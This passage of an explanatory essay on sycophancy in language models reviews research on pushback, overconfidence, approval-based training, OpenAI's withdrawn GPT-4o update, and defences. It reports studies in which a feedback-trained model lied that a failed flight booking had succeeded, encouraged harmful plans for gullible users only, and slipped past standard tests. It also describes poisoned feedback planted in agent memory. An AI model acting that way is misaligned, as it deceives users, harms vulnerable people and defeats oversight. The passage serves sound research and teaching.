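Like self-correction, pushback raises accuracy only if the model's starting accuracy is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and k is the share of right answers that it abandons. For OLMo 2, that limit is 36.8 / (36.8 + 12.8), or 74.2%. The model was already right 76.6% of the time, so pushback lowered its accuracy slightly, although a loss this small could be chance.

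The gains may come from the chance to reason rather than from the objection. Lee's models gave their first answer as a single letter, without working through the problem, so they first reasoned in the long reply that followed the objection. Asking them to reason from the start might have helped just as much. *Not One Belief* (2026), which tested conversational question answering, found that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers but didn't lead them to fix wrong ones. More reasoning may help with an exam problem, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

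Users also give reasons for their comments, and bad reasons can mislead a model. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) added wrong suggestions to probability problems in three ways. The most disruptive cut performance by 34% on average, compared with 11% and 7% for the others. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus did well on the plain problems but became highly vulnerable when the wrong answer came with a misleading, model-written justification. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection against the wrong suggestions.

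These tests count changed answers to questions with a known solution. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that such research doesn't measure how people perceive the replies. We also learn little from these tests about requests where the user is the authority. For example, a model that drops a formal tone because the tenant dislikes it isn't being sycophantic.

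### Clinging to wrong answers

The same model can be both too easily swayed and too stubborn. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then presented advice from a second, fictitious model with a stated accuracy, so that they could compare each response with what Bayes' rule prescribes. For instance, if the first model is 90% sure of its choice and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the first model's confidence should fall to 79%.

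Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answers, compared with advice that supported them. But they were also more confident when they could see their own earlier answer. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, it never changed it. In an ordinary chat the earlier answer is always visible, so a model starts with a bias towards keeping it, which criticism has to overcome.

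Yao and colleagues found another source of stubbornness. Post-training, the supervised and preference training that turns a base model into an assistant, made models favour their chosen answer much more strongly without making them correspondingly more accurate. A suggestion changes an answer only if it outweighs that preference. A model can therefore change its answer less often while giving the user's claim just as much weight, and it keeps more of its wrong answers as well as its right ones. A test that counts only abandoned right answers would score this as an improvement.

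Social pressure can sometimes make a model's beliefs more accurate. *BASIL* (2025) compared models' stated beliefs with Bayesian ones and found that sycophancy increased the error when a model had already changed its beliefs too much, but usually reduced it when the model had changed them too little. The researchers regard the reduction as an accident that hides poor reasoning, because the model would have moved in the same direction if the user had been wrong.

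### How approval teaches agreement

Training a model on people's approval rewards agreement, because people often approve of answers that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, then used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, though people also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about six percentage points.

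Optimisation can turn a small preference among users into a strong tendency in the model. In an invented example, users with a mistaken belief give a thumbs up to 60% of replies that agree with them and 40% of replies that correct them. Under the formula behind DPO, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp((0.6 − 0.4)/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4, and a model that used to agree with 10% of these users now agrees with 45%.

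A preference model can have the same weakness. Sharma and colleagues wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions and scored them with the preference model used for Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a plain correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each from 4,096 attempts.

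Approval isn't the only cause of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that models were sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and that reinforcement learning increased only some forms of sycophancy. The Tülu 3 models that Yao and colleagues studied gave in to objections most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced this tendency. In OLMo 2, the tendency increased at every stage of training. The researchers couldn't identify which part of each training recipe was responsible.

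Thanks from users are biased in the same way as thumbs ratings. If a chatbot tells the tenant that she can stop paying rent, and she replies, "Great, that's what I thought!", a program that mines conversations for feedback will record a success. A feedback-conditioned model will learn to associate praise with that answer. A system that rewards long replies can go wrong in a similar way.

A chatbot's agreement can also make a user's later feedback worse. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who shares a belief with a chatbot and receives evidence chosen to fit it. Because she treats that evidence as independent, she becomes more confident, even if she reasons perfectly. Suppose she is 60% sure she can stop paying rent and thinks the chatbot is four times as likely to agree if she is right. Her confidence rises to 86% when it agrees, although it would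 have agreed either way. If a better model corrects her later, she will object more firmly without knowing any more than before.

### Learning to exploit susceptible users

A model that optimises for approval can learn to do more than agree with users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations with the current model and trained it to make liked replies more likely and disliked replies less likely. The model initially behaved well in almost all the test situations.

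In one situation, the model tried to book a flight and the tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to dislike hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style chats, simulated users rewarded support for harmful plans such as drug use or theft, and the model learned to encourage those plans.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the notes for everyone else implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving the others appropriate advice. The small percentage offered little protection because the model could distinguish the two groups, so it could please susceptible users without displeasing the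 others.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and they showed none when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding up to 75% safety data to the training barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy chats but improved test scores. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about success and instead discouraged the user from booking, which is harder to detect.

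The experiments show that this kind of training can produce such behaviour with modest effort, and the researchers found the same effect in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The results don't measure how often a real service would produce it, because language models played all the users and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

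On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had decided that this behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

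The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes the company's admission in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

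The checks before release had a similar blind spot. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, whose approval had also helped to train the model. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user metrics look good.

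### Checking the comment and its source

As with self-correction, the most reliable defence is outside evidence. The forum post shows that the comment "No, the landlord refused" is wrong, and Tayal and colleagues list test results, search results and responses from other software as further sources. But if the tenant writes, "He has since withdrawn the offer," the post can't show whether she is right, and the model should probably accept her account while making clear that it comes from her.

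Another defence is to weight comments by the reliability of their source, following Bayes' rule. Yao and colleagues found that models already do this to some extent, since a professor's claim influenced them more than an unreliable stranger's. But even a claim from a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time" made the named answer more likely. If the stranger is right 5% of the time on four-option questions, naming an option should reduce that option's odds against any other by a factor of about six. A real service would also have to estimate each user's reliability separately for each subject, because a user who knows about her tenancy may know nothing about Python.

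The source of feedback matters most when people give false feedback on purpose. A hostile user can pose as an honest one, and a false lesson they plant can remain in an agent's stored notes. Tayal and colleagues report that each existing defence covers only a narrow range of attacks, and that in one study, attackers who adapted their methods got past all eight defences. They recommend recording where each piece of feedback came from, so that a system can verify the source and decide how far to trust the feedback.

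Telling a model to resist false claims has had mixed results. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), such an instruction raised the share of correct answers from Qwen by up to 7.2 percentage points. Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, but this made no measurable difference. Lee also adjusted the model's internal activations to make it keep its answers. This reduced the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to 0%, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%.

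A model that recognises a false claim must also say so clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models in five languages often buried a correction among affirming phrases. In a study with 300 crowdworkers, how a model phrased its disagreement affected how well it corrected people's beliefs. A vague correction also makes the user more likely to repeat the claim, and the model may then give in.

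### Training on good and bad corrections

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on both kinds of correction. Two small models discussed trivia questions, with several possible replies at each turn. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct and another for every correct answer that followed from it. The researchers compared replies to the same message and used the higher-scoring one as the preferred answer in DPO. Half the pairs taught the model to resist a false argument and half to accept a true one.

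The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B. The false-claims column gives the share of questions on which a persistent arguer talked the model into a false answer. The last two columns give accuracy on trivia questions before and after the model is told "I don't think so. Are you sure?"

| Training | False claims accepted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
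| Accepting true arguments only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting false arguments only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Both | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Models trained only to resist accepted falsehoods least often, but their average accuracy on the trivia questions fell sharply and varied widely between training runs. Training on both kinds of argument removed the 33-point loss without lowering the starting accuracy. On a separate test with equal numbers of good and bad corrections, this combined training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%.

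These are 2024 models, and the training and balanced test both used trivia questions with known answers. The result still suggests a gap in Klissarov and colleagues' dialogue training, in which the teacher never gave a wrong hint. Adding some false hints and rewarding the student for rejecting them would test whether the student had learned to evaluate criticism or just to follow it.

The trained models decided whether to accept a correction mainly by judging which was more plausible, their own answer or the proposed one. This works when the model has enough knowledge to tell which answer is right. It would fail with a correction that is true but sounds unlikely, such as a tenant's report that her landlord agreed in writing and then changed his mind twice in a day.
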